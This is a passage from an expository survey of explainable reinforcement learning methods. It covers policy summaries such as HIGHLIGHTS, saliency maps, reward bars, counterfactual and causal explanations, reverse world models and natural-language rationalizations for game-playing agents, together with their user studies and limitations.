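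Even a correctly named bar doesn't show what in the scene raises the agent's expected reward. The CoinRun agent's one bar would have to be labelled "coin", although its value estimate peaked at the end wall with or without a coin in view. A spectator who saw a tall "coin" bar beside an empty wall could reasonably have concluded that the agent was looking for the coin and was wrong about where it was.

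## Showing selected scenes of an agent's play

Reward bars and saliency maps explain an agent's choice at one moment, so someone first has to pick the moment, as Iyer and colleagues did for their Ms. Pac-Man clips. A strategy summary is mainly a selection of such moments. A program searches recordings of the agent for a few important scenes and shows them as short videos, which viewers use to work out how the agent tends to behave.

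Amir and Amir (2018) argue in *HIGHLIGHTS* that much of what people would see if they watched an agent play is uninteresting, such as a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour, and that they may give up before anything important happens. Random clips take less time to watch, but they also show mostly common situations, because these fill most of any recording. A random sample of a car's trips might show little except uninterrupted motorway driving, so a viewer would not learn what the car does when another vehicle moves into its lane.

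### How HIGHLIGHTS picks scenes

Amir and Amir's program, also called HIGHLIGHTS, scores each state by how much depends on the agent's choice there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over the actions available in state s. Suppose the Q-values for Ms. Pac-Man's four directions are 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7. The score is 0.3, because the agent's estimate of future reward is nearly the same in every direction. If the Q-values are 10, 9, 2 and −5, perhaps because a ghost is coming down one of the corridors, the score is 15.

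In the original study, the program ran the agent through 50 games and kept five states. Once it had five, it added a new state only if that state scored higher than the lowest of them, which it then dropped. Each chosen state became a clip of 40 states, with 29 before it and 10 after it, so viewers could see how the agent got there and what happened next. To keep clips from overlapping, the program ignored the 50 states after each one it picked. It could miss a state that scored 15 because it had picked one that scored 8 shortly before.

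The five highest scores may all belong to similar narrow escapes from ghosts. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state scores higher. Suppose a summary holds two ghost escapes scoring 15 and 14 and a power pellet scene scoring 6. If the program then finds another ghost escape scoring 14.5, the basic version drops the power pellet scene. The variant keeps it because it compares the new escape with one of the old escapes.

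### Telling good players from bad ones

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The first had trained for 200 games and scored 2,262 points on average, the second for 400 games (2,732 points), and the third for 2,000 games (3,826 points). Forty people recruited online saw summaries of two agents side by side, without the scores, and chose which agent should play for them, earning a small bonus if they picked the better one. Everyone made these choices with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips, and clips from the start of the recording, which imitate what a viewer would see by watching from the beginning until time ran out.

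People chose correctly most often with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds of a correct choice (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 12 times as high as with the opening clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but for all three in a second experiment with 48 people.

The opening clips misled participants most on the easiest comparison, between the weakest agent and the strongest. Participants often called the strongest agent's early play risky, and one expected its "risky turns" to end its game first. The HIGHLIGHTS summary of that agent showed it escaping ghosts and then eating the power pellets that let it eat the ghosts.

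The second experiment also tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high as with the basic version. Participants often mentioned a clip in which the weaker agent got caught, or one in which the stronger agent ate ghosts. The variant made no significant difference for the other two pairs.

These results show that people can judge an agent's skill from a few clips. They are weaker evidence that people understand its strategy, since someone can pick the better player by noticing which one eats more ghosts. In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

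### How a selection misleads

Viewers can easily mistake dramatic moments for typical ones. If one of a summary's five clips shows Ms. Pac-Man getting caught, viewers can't tell from the clip whether this happens in every game or once in 50. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes based their choice on a single event like this, and they recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. A caption such as "seen in 1 of 50 games" would be a simple way to do so.

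A more serious problem is that the scores come from the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. Suppose a deep Q-network kept running into ghosts because getting caught carried no penalty, like the agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied. Its Q-values for moving towards a ghost and away from it would be similar, so meetings with ghosts would get low scores. The summary would probably leave out the fault that a viewer needs to see.

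Errors can also push unimportant scenes into the summary. Suppose all four directions are really worth about 10, but the agent has hardly tried one of them and estimates it at −20. The state then scores 30, and viewers see an ordinary corridor presented as a key moment. The more actions a game has, the more chances there are for such an error.

Participants found HIGHLIGHTS significantly more helpful than the other summaries only for the best-trained agent. Amir and Amir think the weaker agents' inaccurate Q-values may be one reason. Those agents also had fewer skills to show, so the study can't separate the two explanations. The researchers suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that a summary doesn't depend entirely on the Q-values of the agent it describes.

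### Adding saliency maps

Clips show what an agent did but not what it was reacting to. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether saliency maps could supply that information. They trained three deep Q-network agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One learned from the ordinary score, one received rewards only for power pellets, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

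Each of 133 participants saw one of four kinds of summary. The clips were either random or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps laid over the video. Participants described each agent's strategy in their own words and selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. Two of the researchers wrote down the correct answers beforehand. Participants also chose which of two agents should play for them, as in the original study.

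The selection of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at selecting the important objects and more satisfied with what they saw. Among people without maps, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. The maps made no significant difference, though there was a trend towards improvement in written descriptions when people had maps with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and in choices of agent when they had maps with random clips.

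The descriptions suggest that people learned different things from the two kinds of explanation. Maps helped them recognise that the agent relied on Pac-Man's position, while the chosen clips did more to show its goals, such as power pills. Most participants who saw maps, however, never mentioned the maps when justifying their answers. One could see where the colour was but not whether it indicated good play, and didn't know whether to prefer an AI that "'looked' around more at the board" or one that focused on a small area.

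Huber and colleagues also point out that testing local explanations requires choosing which decisions to explain, and that this choice may strongly affect how well people understand the agent. They think Anderson and colleagues implicitly picked meaningful decisions for their strategy-game study. The same explanations might have helped less for randomly chosen decisions.

### Adding reward bars

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues tried reward bars instead of maps. In their studies, 127 people judged cars on a simulated motorway and 159 judged Ms. Pac-Man agents. The four groups again saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without the bars. People who got bars saw still images instead of videos, because the earlier study suggested that local explanations are hard to follow in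 video.

Both teams also changed the importance score for Ms. Pac-Man, using the gap between the best and second-best Q-values rather than the best and worst. The Atari game has nine joystick actions, some of them redundant, and the agents often ignore the redundant ones and give them low Q-values, so a large gap between the best and worst actions is weak evidence that a state is important. The new formula can reverse the order of two states. For example, a state with Q-values of 10, 9, 2 and −5 scores 15 under the original formula and 1 under the new one, while a state with 10, 2, 1 and 0 scores 10 under the original and 8 under the new one. The original favours scenes with one terrible option, even if no sensible player would consider it, while the new one favours scenes with only one good option.

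Participants had to say which of two rewards mattered more to the agent, such as the reward for driving fast or the one for keeping to the right-hand lane. Knowing the points for each event would not always have given them the answer. One Ms. Pac-Man agent received 1 point for a dot, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, yet it concentrated on dots because the maze contains so many of them.

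The bars significantly improved people's answers in both settings. HIGHLIGHTS clips were significantly better than random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man, and once people had bars, how the program chose the clips made no significant difference overall. The choice may have mattered when two priorities were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who had bars were right 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS clips and 44% with random ones, but the margins of error overlap.

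Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the test suited the bars, since a bar chart comes close to showing the agent's priorities directly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, the same numbers that the bars display. They trained the agents with HRA, whose separate estimates can be poor predictions of what an agent will later collect.

### Scenes chosen to answer a question

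Two agents are hard to compare from separate summaries. One summary may show an escape from a ghost and the other a detour to a power pellet, so viewers cannot tell whether the agents would behave differently in the same situation. Amir and Amir suggested summarising disagreements by showing states in which the two agents' actions differ, and *I Don't Think So* (2021) takes up this idea.

A program can find disagreements between two agents by letting one play and checking at every state what the other would do. Where the actions differ, it can continue the game from that state once with each agent and show both versions. Many differences are trivial, such as taking two equally good ways around a block, so the program also has to rank them by how far apart the outcomes are. For example, two agents might play alike until a ghost comes close, when one retreats and the other slips past to reach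 a pellet, which would show a user which agent is more cautious. This method would never reveal a fault that both agents share, because they don't disagree about it.

Someone puzzled by a single move needs a scene related to that move. The Dataset Similarity Explanation, one of four methods that Towers and colleagues compared in 2025, finds a moment from training that resembles the current one and replays what happened next. If Ms. Pac-Man is heading for a power pill with two ghosts behind her, the clip might show her eating the pill and turning on the ghosts, which suggests that the agent is trying to do the same now. People can watch such a clip without learning about Q-values or colour maps. But two screens can look almost the same and differ in the one ghost that matters to the agent's choice, and a clip from early in training may show behaviour the agent has since abandoned.

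To help users predict an agent's actions, some programs pick the scenes from which a learner could best reconstruct the rest of the policy. According to Huber and colleagues, earlier studies found that people predicted better when the program's model of the learner matched their own reasoning. But people may reason differently in different contexts, so no single model will always fit.

Users can also choose the scenes themselves. Rachum and colleagues describe a tool called ASQ-IT, in which a user states how a scene should begin and end, and the tool plays recordings that match. For example, the user can ask for scenes in which the agent's car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. Each condition has to be true or false, so a user can't express a matter of degree, such as how closely the car follows others. Users also have to suspect a problem before they can search for it.

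### Summaries of a team

A few clips are less useful for a team of robots that each follow their own policy and see only nearby squares. An operator needs to know which robots work together and which tasks must come first, and may not be able to tell from watching one robot at a time. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) therefore summarise the order of tasks instead of selecting scenes.

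Their program lists the tasks that each robot completed, in order, and merges the lists into one diagram. Every task appears once, with the names of the robots that did it, and arrows show which tasks came before others. Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire and then helps carry a victim, while robot 2 clears some rubble and then helps carry the same victim. Arrows lead from the fire and the rubble to the victim, but no arrow connects the fire and the rubble, since neither robot's list shows which came first.

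In the user study, 20 people saw this information as a table of robots and tasks with a list of ordering rules. They saw the three most frequent plans from 100 runs and how often each occurred. They answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. Each person also used a baseline summary, which showed a flowchart for each robot. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summary and 3.1 with the baseline, a significant difference. They rated the new summary as more complete, but not significantly better in other respects, such as how satisfying or trustworthy it was.

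With the baseline, people had to compare the flowcharts to work out how the robots cooperated, so it was at a disadvantage on questions about the whole team. The new summary may also be less helpful for larger teams. In a computer test with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so the three most frequent plans would cover only three runs. An operator who planned around them would usually see the robots do something else.

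### Explaining one recurring behaviour

None of these summaries is designed for a user who has noticed a pattern and wants to know its cause, such as a car that keeps driving too close to others. In March 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed explaining such patterns directly, through a number m(π) that measures how strongly the policy π shows the behaviour. For tailgating, they suggest

m(π) = E[ 1 − π(slower | o) ]

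where o is a saved situation in which the agent's car is close behind another, π(slower | o) is the probability that it slows down, and E is the average over all the saved situations. If there are three situations and the probabilities of slowing down are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the measure is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.5. A car that always slowed down would score 0. Programmers can recalculate the number after each change to the policy without running the simulator again.

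The question "why does the car tailgate?" then becomes "why is this number high?". Rachum and colleagues outline how three existing methods could help answer it. One would look for the training experiences that pushed the number up. Another would calculate how much each piece of information, such as the distance to the next car, contributes to it. The last would search for the smallest change to the policy that brings the number down. For example, the car might only need to brake more often when another vehicle is close ahead.

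So far, the researchers have demonstrated only the measurement step and have not tested the approach on users. In a driving simulator, they picked six situations in which the agent's move led to a crash two steps later, and tracked how likely the agent was to make those moves over the course of training. The agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping right. Later it learned to speed up, which caused more crashes but earned enough extra reward to make up for them.

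The score also depends on which situations someone saves, much as a summary depends on which scenes a program picks. In an example from Rachum and colleagues, the saved situations for overtaking show the other car 20 metres ahead, so a policy that overtakes just as often but pulls out at 10 metres gets a misleadingly low score. A particular policy may also never reach some of the saved situations. Its probabilities there can be arbitrary, so the score may reflect a habit that the car would never show on the road.

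## Explaining why the agent did one thing and not another

A selection of scenes can show that Ms. Pac-Man often passes up cherries, but someone who expected her to turn left will still ask why she went down instead. A program can answer by showing what each move leads to, for example that going down clears a row of dots while going left brings only a cherry. It can also give a counterfactual explanation, which shows a changed situation in which the agent would have turned left, such as the same corridor without a ghost at the far end.

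An explanation that traces a move's consequences suits a spectator who wants to know why the move was useful. An operator may get more use from an explanation of what change in the situation would have led the agent to act differently, because it suggests what to alter.

### From an action to a goal

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) generated chains of consequences for an agent that plays a simplified StarCraft II. The agent has four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking. They drew a graph by hand that connects nine quantities in the game, such as the numbers of barracks and army units. They call it an action influence graph because each arrow means that one quantity affects another when the agent takes a particular action. For example, the arrows from supply depots and barracks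 to army units apply only when the agent trains marines. The graph ends at destroyed enemy units and destroyed buildings, which earn the agent reward.

The arrows don't show how large each effect is. A program learns this from records of the agent's training, using a separate equation for each quantity and each action that affects it. In the simplest version, the equation for army units has the form

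army units after training marines = a + b × supply depots + c × barracks

where the program adjusts a, b and c until the equation fits the records. A record in which the agent trains marines changes this equation and leaves the equations for other actions alone.

In the paper's main example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. It builds another supply depot, and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action:

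supply depots → army units → destroyed units and buildings

barracks → army units → destroyed units and buildings

The program then uses the equations to simulate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. The result is the same situation with 3 supply depots instead of 1. The program keeps only the differences between the actual and simulated situations and adds the goal. A template turns this into a sentence: building a supply depot is more desirable, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

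The program has found something useful, but the sentence leaves out most of it, including the barracks the user asked about and the numbers 1 and 3. "The agent has one supply depot and would build barracks if it had three" would answer the question better and help the user predict a later move.

For longer chains, the program keeps only the first quantity that the action changes, the last one before the reward, and the reward itself. This shortens the answer, but a newcomer may need the omitted steps to see how a building contributes to a battle.

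### Better predictions without more trust

To test whether the answers help, the researchers recruited 120 people online and divided them into four groups. One group saw only video of the agent. Another also got explanations that named a quantity the action was likely to increase. The other two got causal explanations, one from the ordinary graph and the other from a more detailed one that included smaller actions. Participants who got explanations watched five short clips, chose their own "why" and "why not" questions about each, and read the answers next to the relevant part of the graph.

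Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Quantity the action increases | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The ordinary causal explanations were significantly better than giving no explanation or naming a quantity. The detailed version was not significantly better than either, so adding smaller actions to the graph did not help. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, which is close to the average for people without explanations. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the causal group's average stayed at 10.90, so its members predicted about 68% of the actions correctly, compared with about 53% for the group without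 explanations.

However, the groups did not differ significantly on any rating of trust, which covered how confident participants were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. The researchers suggest that trust may take more interaction, or that "perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second suggestion is right, the result is good, because an explanation that made people trust a weak player would have misled them.

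A more basic problem is that the equations describe how the game responds to actions, while the policy determines which action the agent takes. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up study, acknowledges that the causal explanations explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. If the agent built supply depots out of a habit left over from training, the program would still explain that they help win battles.

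Madumal and colleagues checked the equations against the agent's behaviour. They used the equations to calculate which action would change the game most, and predicted that the agent would take it. These predictions were right up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% of the time in a simulation of a walking robot, where the agent can move each joint by any amount instead of choosing from a list of actions. High accuracy makes the explanations more credible, but two programs can often choose the same action for different reasons.

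### Naming the action that comes later

The follow-up study takes the agent's reasons from a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests trained to imitate the agent's choices. The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the equations did in all six settings where the researchers compared them, including the walking robot, where its accuracy was 68%. A test in the tree counts as a reason only if it concerns a quantity on the action's causal chain. This excludes tests that correlate with an action but play no part in its effects.

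The explanation also includes the distal action, a later action that the present one makes possible. A small neural network predicts it from earlier situations and actions. The idea came from explanations that people had written. When the agent trains marines instead of building barracks, the distal explanation is that it has fewer than the optimal 18 army units, and that training marines enables an attack to destroy enemy units and buildings. The causal explanation includes the extra army units and the goal but leaves out the attack.

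It isn't clear where the 18 comes from. In this case, the paper gives the current number of army units as 10 and the number at which the agent would choose barracks as 5. A user who trusted the 18 could learn the wrong rule.

In the user study, 90 people each worked through three tasks built with StarCraft II, with a different type of explanation for each. In the first two, they predicted what the agent would do next as it fought an enemy or rescued a missing unit. In the third, they built a series of structures together with the agent and had to say what they themselves should do next. These were the shares of correct answers:

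| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper reports two figures for causal explanations in the fighting task.) Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every task, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the task where people worked with the agent. That was also the only task in which people rated distal explanations significantly higher on every measure of quality.

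The researchers say they don't know why the advantage was so large there. A teammate may mostly need to know what the agent is preparing for, and an explanation that names the distal action says this directly. But the two types of explanation also took their reasons from different sources, the tree and the equations, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from naming the distal action.

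### Redrawing the screen

Many agents learn from the screen image, so they have no ready-made list of quantities to put in a graph. A program can instead redraw the image so that the agent would act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill in the top right corner. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to recognise the path. In the redrawn image, the ghost is gone and Pac-Man takes the shortest path, which suggests the ghost was the reason.

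The method treats the task like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background alone. It sorts frames from the agent's play by the action the agent chose in each, then trains two neural networks against each other. The generator redraws a frame from the "up" group, say, so that it belongs in the "right" group. The discriminator learns to distinguish redrawn frames from real ones and to guess which action goes with a frame. Training reduces the generator's total error,

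L = L_real + L_action + 10 · L_return

L_real is high if the frame looks artificial, and L_action is high if the discriminator predicts the wrong action for it. The generator also turns the new frame back into an "up" frame, and L_return measures how far the result is from the original. Changes unrelated to the action are hard to undo, so this term discourages them.

The researchers then gave redrawn frames to the agents to see whether they would take the intended action. The three Pac-Man agents did so in 46%, 49% and 59% of cases, and two agents that play Space Invaders did so in 53% and 70%. With an older method by Olson and colleagues, the rate was only 17% to 28%. Even with the newer method, a spectator shown a Pac-Man frame labelled "right" has roughly an even chance of seeing a scene where the agent would do something else.

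Part of the reason may be that the generator trains on the discriminator's prediction about the agent, without using the agent itself. The test also gives the agent four copies of one redrawn frame instead of the four successive frames that normally show how things move, so a ghost that was approaching appears to stand still.

For the user study, Huber and colleagues trained one Pac-Man agent on the usual score, one only on eating power pills, and one only on staying alive. They kept the data of 81 people, who saw five important scenes for each agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Some people saw only the scenes, while others could also move a slider that gradually turned each scene into a redrawn version, made with either the new method or the older one. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, for one point per agent. The average was 0.8 out of 3 without redrawn frames,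 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one, which was significantly higher than the other two averages.

People who saw the older method's frames scored higher than people who saw none, although the researchers had expected the method to do harm because most of its frames did not change the agent's action. A redrawn frame can apparently direct attention to the right kind of object even when the scene as a whole is wrong. This helps people name an object that matters, but anyone who relied on the exact scene to control the agent would often fail.

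People who saw the older method's frames were significantly less satisfied than those who saw no frames, and the new method's frames didn't raise satisfaction either. Some people complained about artefacts, the smudges and stray shapes that redrawing leaves behind.

### Situations the agent could reach

Redrawing can also produce a scene that the rules don't allow. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) point out in *RACCER* that two scenes can look almost the same and still be many moves apart. In a game with locked doors, a picture of the agent on the other side of a wall differs by one square, but getting there may take a long detour. Their program therefore starts from the present situation and searches for a series of actions that leads to a situation where the agent would take the action the user asked about.

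It prefers series for which the following sum is small:

L = R + F + S

R is the number of actions needed, scaled between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself, which the program estimates from the Q-values. S is the share of simulated attempts in which the agent doesn't take the desired action at the end, since chance events may interfere on the way. The program can also weight the three terms differently.

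In an invented example, a user asks why the agent didn't shoot a dragon, and R is the number of actions divided by a maximum of 20. The agent could walk around a tree in two moves, which it would choose with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and would then shoot in 9 of 10 simulations. That gives R = 0.1, F = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and S = 0.1, for a total of 0.8. The agent could instead chop the tree down in one move, which it would choose with a probability of only 0.05, and would then shoot in every simulation. That gives R = 0.05, F = 0.95 and S = 0, for a total of 1.0. The program shows the walk around the tree because it better reflects what the agent tends to do.

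The researchers compared their program with the redrawing method in such a dragon game, played on a five-by-five grid. All the situations their program found were possible under the rules and led to the intended action. Redrawing produced possible situations 76% of the time and the intended action 58% of the time. When the agent had trained for a tenth as long, 47% of the redrawn situations were possible. The researchers note that the redrawing method was designed for images, so a small grid may not suit it.

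However, the program found no answer in 123 of 500 cases. In 80 of them, a well-trained agent would never take the action in question, so no answer existed. In the other 43, the search missed an answer that existed. The search also needs a copy of the game to try out actions in, which an operator of a real machine may not have.

In the user study, 63 people saw situations from the search and 58 saw redrawn ones. Each person studied ten scenes for each of two agents, with examples of situations in which the agent would have chopped or shot instead. They then predicted the agents' actions in new scenes without any explanation. The search group was right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for the redrawn group. The difference is statistically significant but small. Because no group studied the agents without explanations, the study can't show whether either method is better than just watching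 the agent. People also rated the situations from the search as more useful, detailed and complete, but not as more trustworthy or reliable.

The researchers showed participants only realistic scenes, so the comparison doesn't measure how badly an impossible scene might mislead people. It also covers only one kind of explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish "had your income been higher, you would have got the loan" from "if you increase your income, you will get the loan", and their program gives the second kind. It can show what will make the agent shoot the dragon, but not necessarily what would have made it shoot a moment ago.

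### What the agent should have found

In May 2025, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* introduced a method for agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the situation after an action. Such agents use the model to practise without acting in the real environment. The method adds a second network, the reverse world model, which predicts the situation before an action. It trains on the same records as the world model, in reverse order.

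Suppose a kitchen robot walks past the stove, and a user asks why it didn't use the stove. The ordinary world model predicts what would have happened if it had. The reverse model starts from that outcome and the action, and generates a picture of what the kitchen should have looked like beforehand. If the picture shows the stove one square to the left of its current position, the user can suspect that someone moved it, and can move it back without retraining the robot.

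The researchers tested this by showing 70 people videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world. The recipes call for odd ingredients such as lava, so that common sense would help little. The agent had learned each recipe in a world that never changed, and the researchers then altered that world. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone also saw four stills from the video. For 37 people, each still came with a picture generated by the reverse model, and the other 33 saw no such pictures.

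The first hypothesis was that the generated pictures would help people find the cause of the failure, and they did so for every kind of change:

| Change | With generated pictures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Object not needed for the recipe removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

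The removal of an object the recipe didn't need was the hardest change to find. The agent's behaviour depended on that object too, but people would naturally look for something that matters to making coffee.

The second, third and fourth hypotheses also held. People with the pictures were more satisfied with the error reports, reported more trust, and found the task less demanding. They took about as long as the others, 3.6 minutes per failure compared with 3.7.

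The gain in accuracy is large, but the comparison favored the method. The agent had only ever seen one arrangement of the objects, so the generated pictures of what it should have found largely showed the room before anyone tampered with it. The people without generated pictures never saw that arrangement, and a photograph of it might have helped them just as much. No such photograph exists for a world that changes all the time, where the reverse model might be more valuable or might generate worse pictures. The researchers note that the model can only draw on situations like those in training.

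The result on trust is also hard to interpret. Participants had just watched the agent fail four times, and the researchers had made it fragile on purpose, so more trust in it would have been unwarranted. At least one survey question referred to "the tool", which some participants may have taken to mean the error report.

### Learning the graph from play

The methods that change the situation don't need a causal graph, but both StarCraft II studies relied on one that the researchers drew by hand. Drawing it was manageable for nine quantities, but the researchers acknowledge in the follow-up study that this may be infeasible in larger settings. The graph may also contain the researchers' own beliefs about good play. If they leave out an arrow, no explanation will include the effect it represents, even if the agent depends on that effect.

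In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learn the arrows in a causal graph from recordings of play. They tested this mainly on MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build barracks and produce units. Experts first choose what to count, such as each side's workers, barracks and types of fighting unit. For every pair of counts, a program then estimates how the second would change if the first were higher and all the others stayed the same. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of its estimates across the recorded situations have the same sign. With 14 counts, this took half a second, while two standard methods for learning causal graphs took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds.

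The program makes one graph for the whole set of recordings and can make another for a single moment, with a number on each arrow for the strength of the effect. In one scene, the blue side had just started building barracks. The graph for that moment linked more blue barracks to more blue Ranged units, which attack from a distance, and more blue Ranged units to fewer red Heavy units. A few steps later, a Ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed a red Heavy unit. The graph also showed that more blue Heavy units would reduce the number of red ones, and when the researchers simulated this choice, a blue Heavy unit destroyed a red one. A user could conclude from this that either choice would have worked.

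People still supply the counts. The method assumes that these include everything relevant, but in MicroRTS they leave out the units' positions. If an agent builds fighters whenever an enemy approaches its base, the graph can only link this to some count that tends to change at the same time. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour that don't recover its internal reasoning. To check the graphs, they used them to predict the agent's actions. In a reduced version of MicroRTS, the predictions were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the tree did better, with 94.1% against 91.4%.

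Eight strategy-game experts, each with more than seven years of experience, rated the explanations. They were recruited through a mailing list for graduate students. With a graph for the current moment, they correctly answered all 8 questions about what would happen next. Without it, they answered 4 of 8 correctly, although they could look at earlier moments and at importance scores for each feature. They gave the graphs average ratings above 4 out of 5 on most measures. Zhang and colleagues call this exploratory evidence, since eight people are too few for a statistical comparison.

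One expert thought beginners would quickly get used to the graphs, but no beginners took part. Another expert was confused by two arrows that showed Heavy and Ranged units reducing each other, until the experimenter explained that the agent had to trade one off against the other. Someone who had never played a strategy game would probably need more help than this expert did.

### From one decision to a strategy

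An answer about one move is more useful if it also helps people predict the next. In the first StarCraft II study, half of the prediction tasks involved behaviour that participants could explain with a chain they had already seen. The other half required them to combine chains from different clips, and they did only slightly worse on these. That is encouraging, though the agent had just four actions and every chain ended in the same goal.

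Choosing between agents was harder. Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two Pac-Man agents should play for them to score more points, and which to survive longer. Redrawn frames made no significant difference, although they had helped the same people recognise which objects mattered to each agent. The game's scoring may explain the difficulty. The agent trained to stay alive survived about nine times as long as the one trained on the usual score, but scored less than half as many points, because eating ghosts is worth so many points. Someone who understood both agents perfectly could still choose wrongly if they assumed that a longer game brings more points.

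This excuse is weaker for the dragon game. One of its agents went around walls because chopping them down was expensive, and the other chopped through them to save time. Participants had to say which agent would keep costs low and which would finish quickly, so the two questions matched the agents' preferences almost exactly. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, but people who had seen searched situations got only 53% right, and those who had seen redrawn ones got 59%. The same people had correctly predicted more than 70% of the individual actions.

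An agent's path is clear in many scenes, so a person can learn that it shoots in those scenes and still overlook the few where it meets a wall. To reveal the preference, a program would have to show both agents at the same wall, or one agent at several walls, varying only the cost of chopping. The studies instead explained scenes one at a time and left people to find the pattern.

A graph of the whole game can mix the agent's strategy with the game's rules. In the MicroRTS graph, an arrow leads from barracks to Light units, a type of fighter that only barracks can make. Any agent that built Light units could have produced this arrow. A newcomer would learn a rule of the game from it, but hardly anything about how this agent differs from another.

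## Explanations in ordinary language

Sentences are easier to understand than causal graphs or saliency maps, which take some learning to read. But a trained game agent works with numbers, so a program that explains it in words needs another source for its wording. Madumal and colleagues produced explanations by filling in prepared templates. Researchers at Georgia Tech asked people to play the agent's game and say aloud why they made each move, then trained a neural network to produce similar sentences.

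*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) uses the game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then jump between floating logs to cross a river. The paper points out that reinforcement learning doesn't learn to play the game the way people do, and that users can't be expected to know why such an agent makes certain decisions.

### From spoken reasons to written ones

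For the 2017 system, 12 people recorded themselves playing and matched their transcribed remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers turned these into a grammar, a set of rules for producing sentences that suit each situation and move, and trained the network on the grammar's output. In situations not used in training, the network's sentence matched the right rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the map was. Always choosing the most common rule would have matched 17% to 20% of the time. The grammar uses only the board and the move, so a match shows that the sentence suits the situation, but not that it gives the agent's reason for moving.

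In 2019, Ehsan and colleagues dropped the grammar and trained the network directly on more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and the microphone switched on. Software transcribed the player's explanation, and the player could correct it immediately or while stepping through a replay at the end. A button let players reuse an explanation when they repeated a move.

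The program then wrote each game screen as a string of symbols, one for each square, and added the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives. The network has an encoder, which turns the symbols into numbers, and a decoder, which uses these numbers to produce a sentence word by word, giving more weight to some parts of the input than to others. Training adjusts both parts until the decoder's sentences resemble the players' remarks. After that, the network can produce a sentence for any game screen and move.

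In Communications of the ACM, Ehsan compares this to translating French into English, with the agent's internal state as the source language. The comparison is a little misleading, because a French sentence already contains the meaning its translation should have, while the network's input contains no reasons. The input is only the board, the move and the number of lives, without the agent's Q-values. The reasons come from the players. If they usually said they had moved right to avoid a car, the network learns to produce that reason when the frog moves right beside a car.

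### A small window and the whole board

The Frogger agent played well when its input was only a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog. The researchers trained one version of the sentence network on the same window and another on the whole board. For the whole-board version, they gave each square a 20% chance of being blanked out during training, so that the network would use every part of the board and not rely on coincidences.

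For one move, the small-window version generated the explanation "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The whole-board version generated a much longer and slightly garbled sentence, which included a prediction that the logs further up would not arrive in time and a plan to jump off if the log drifted towards the edge of the screen.

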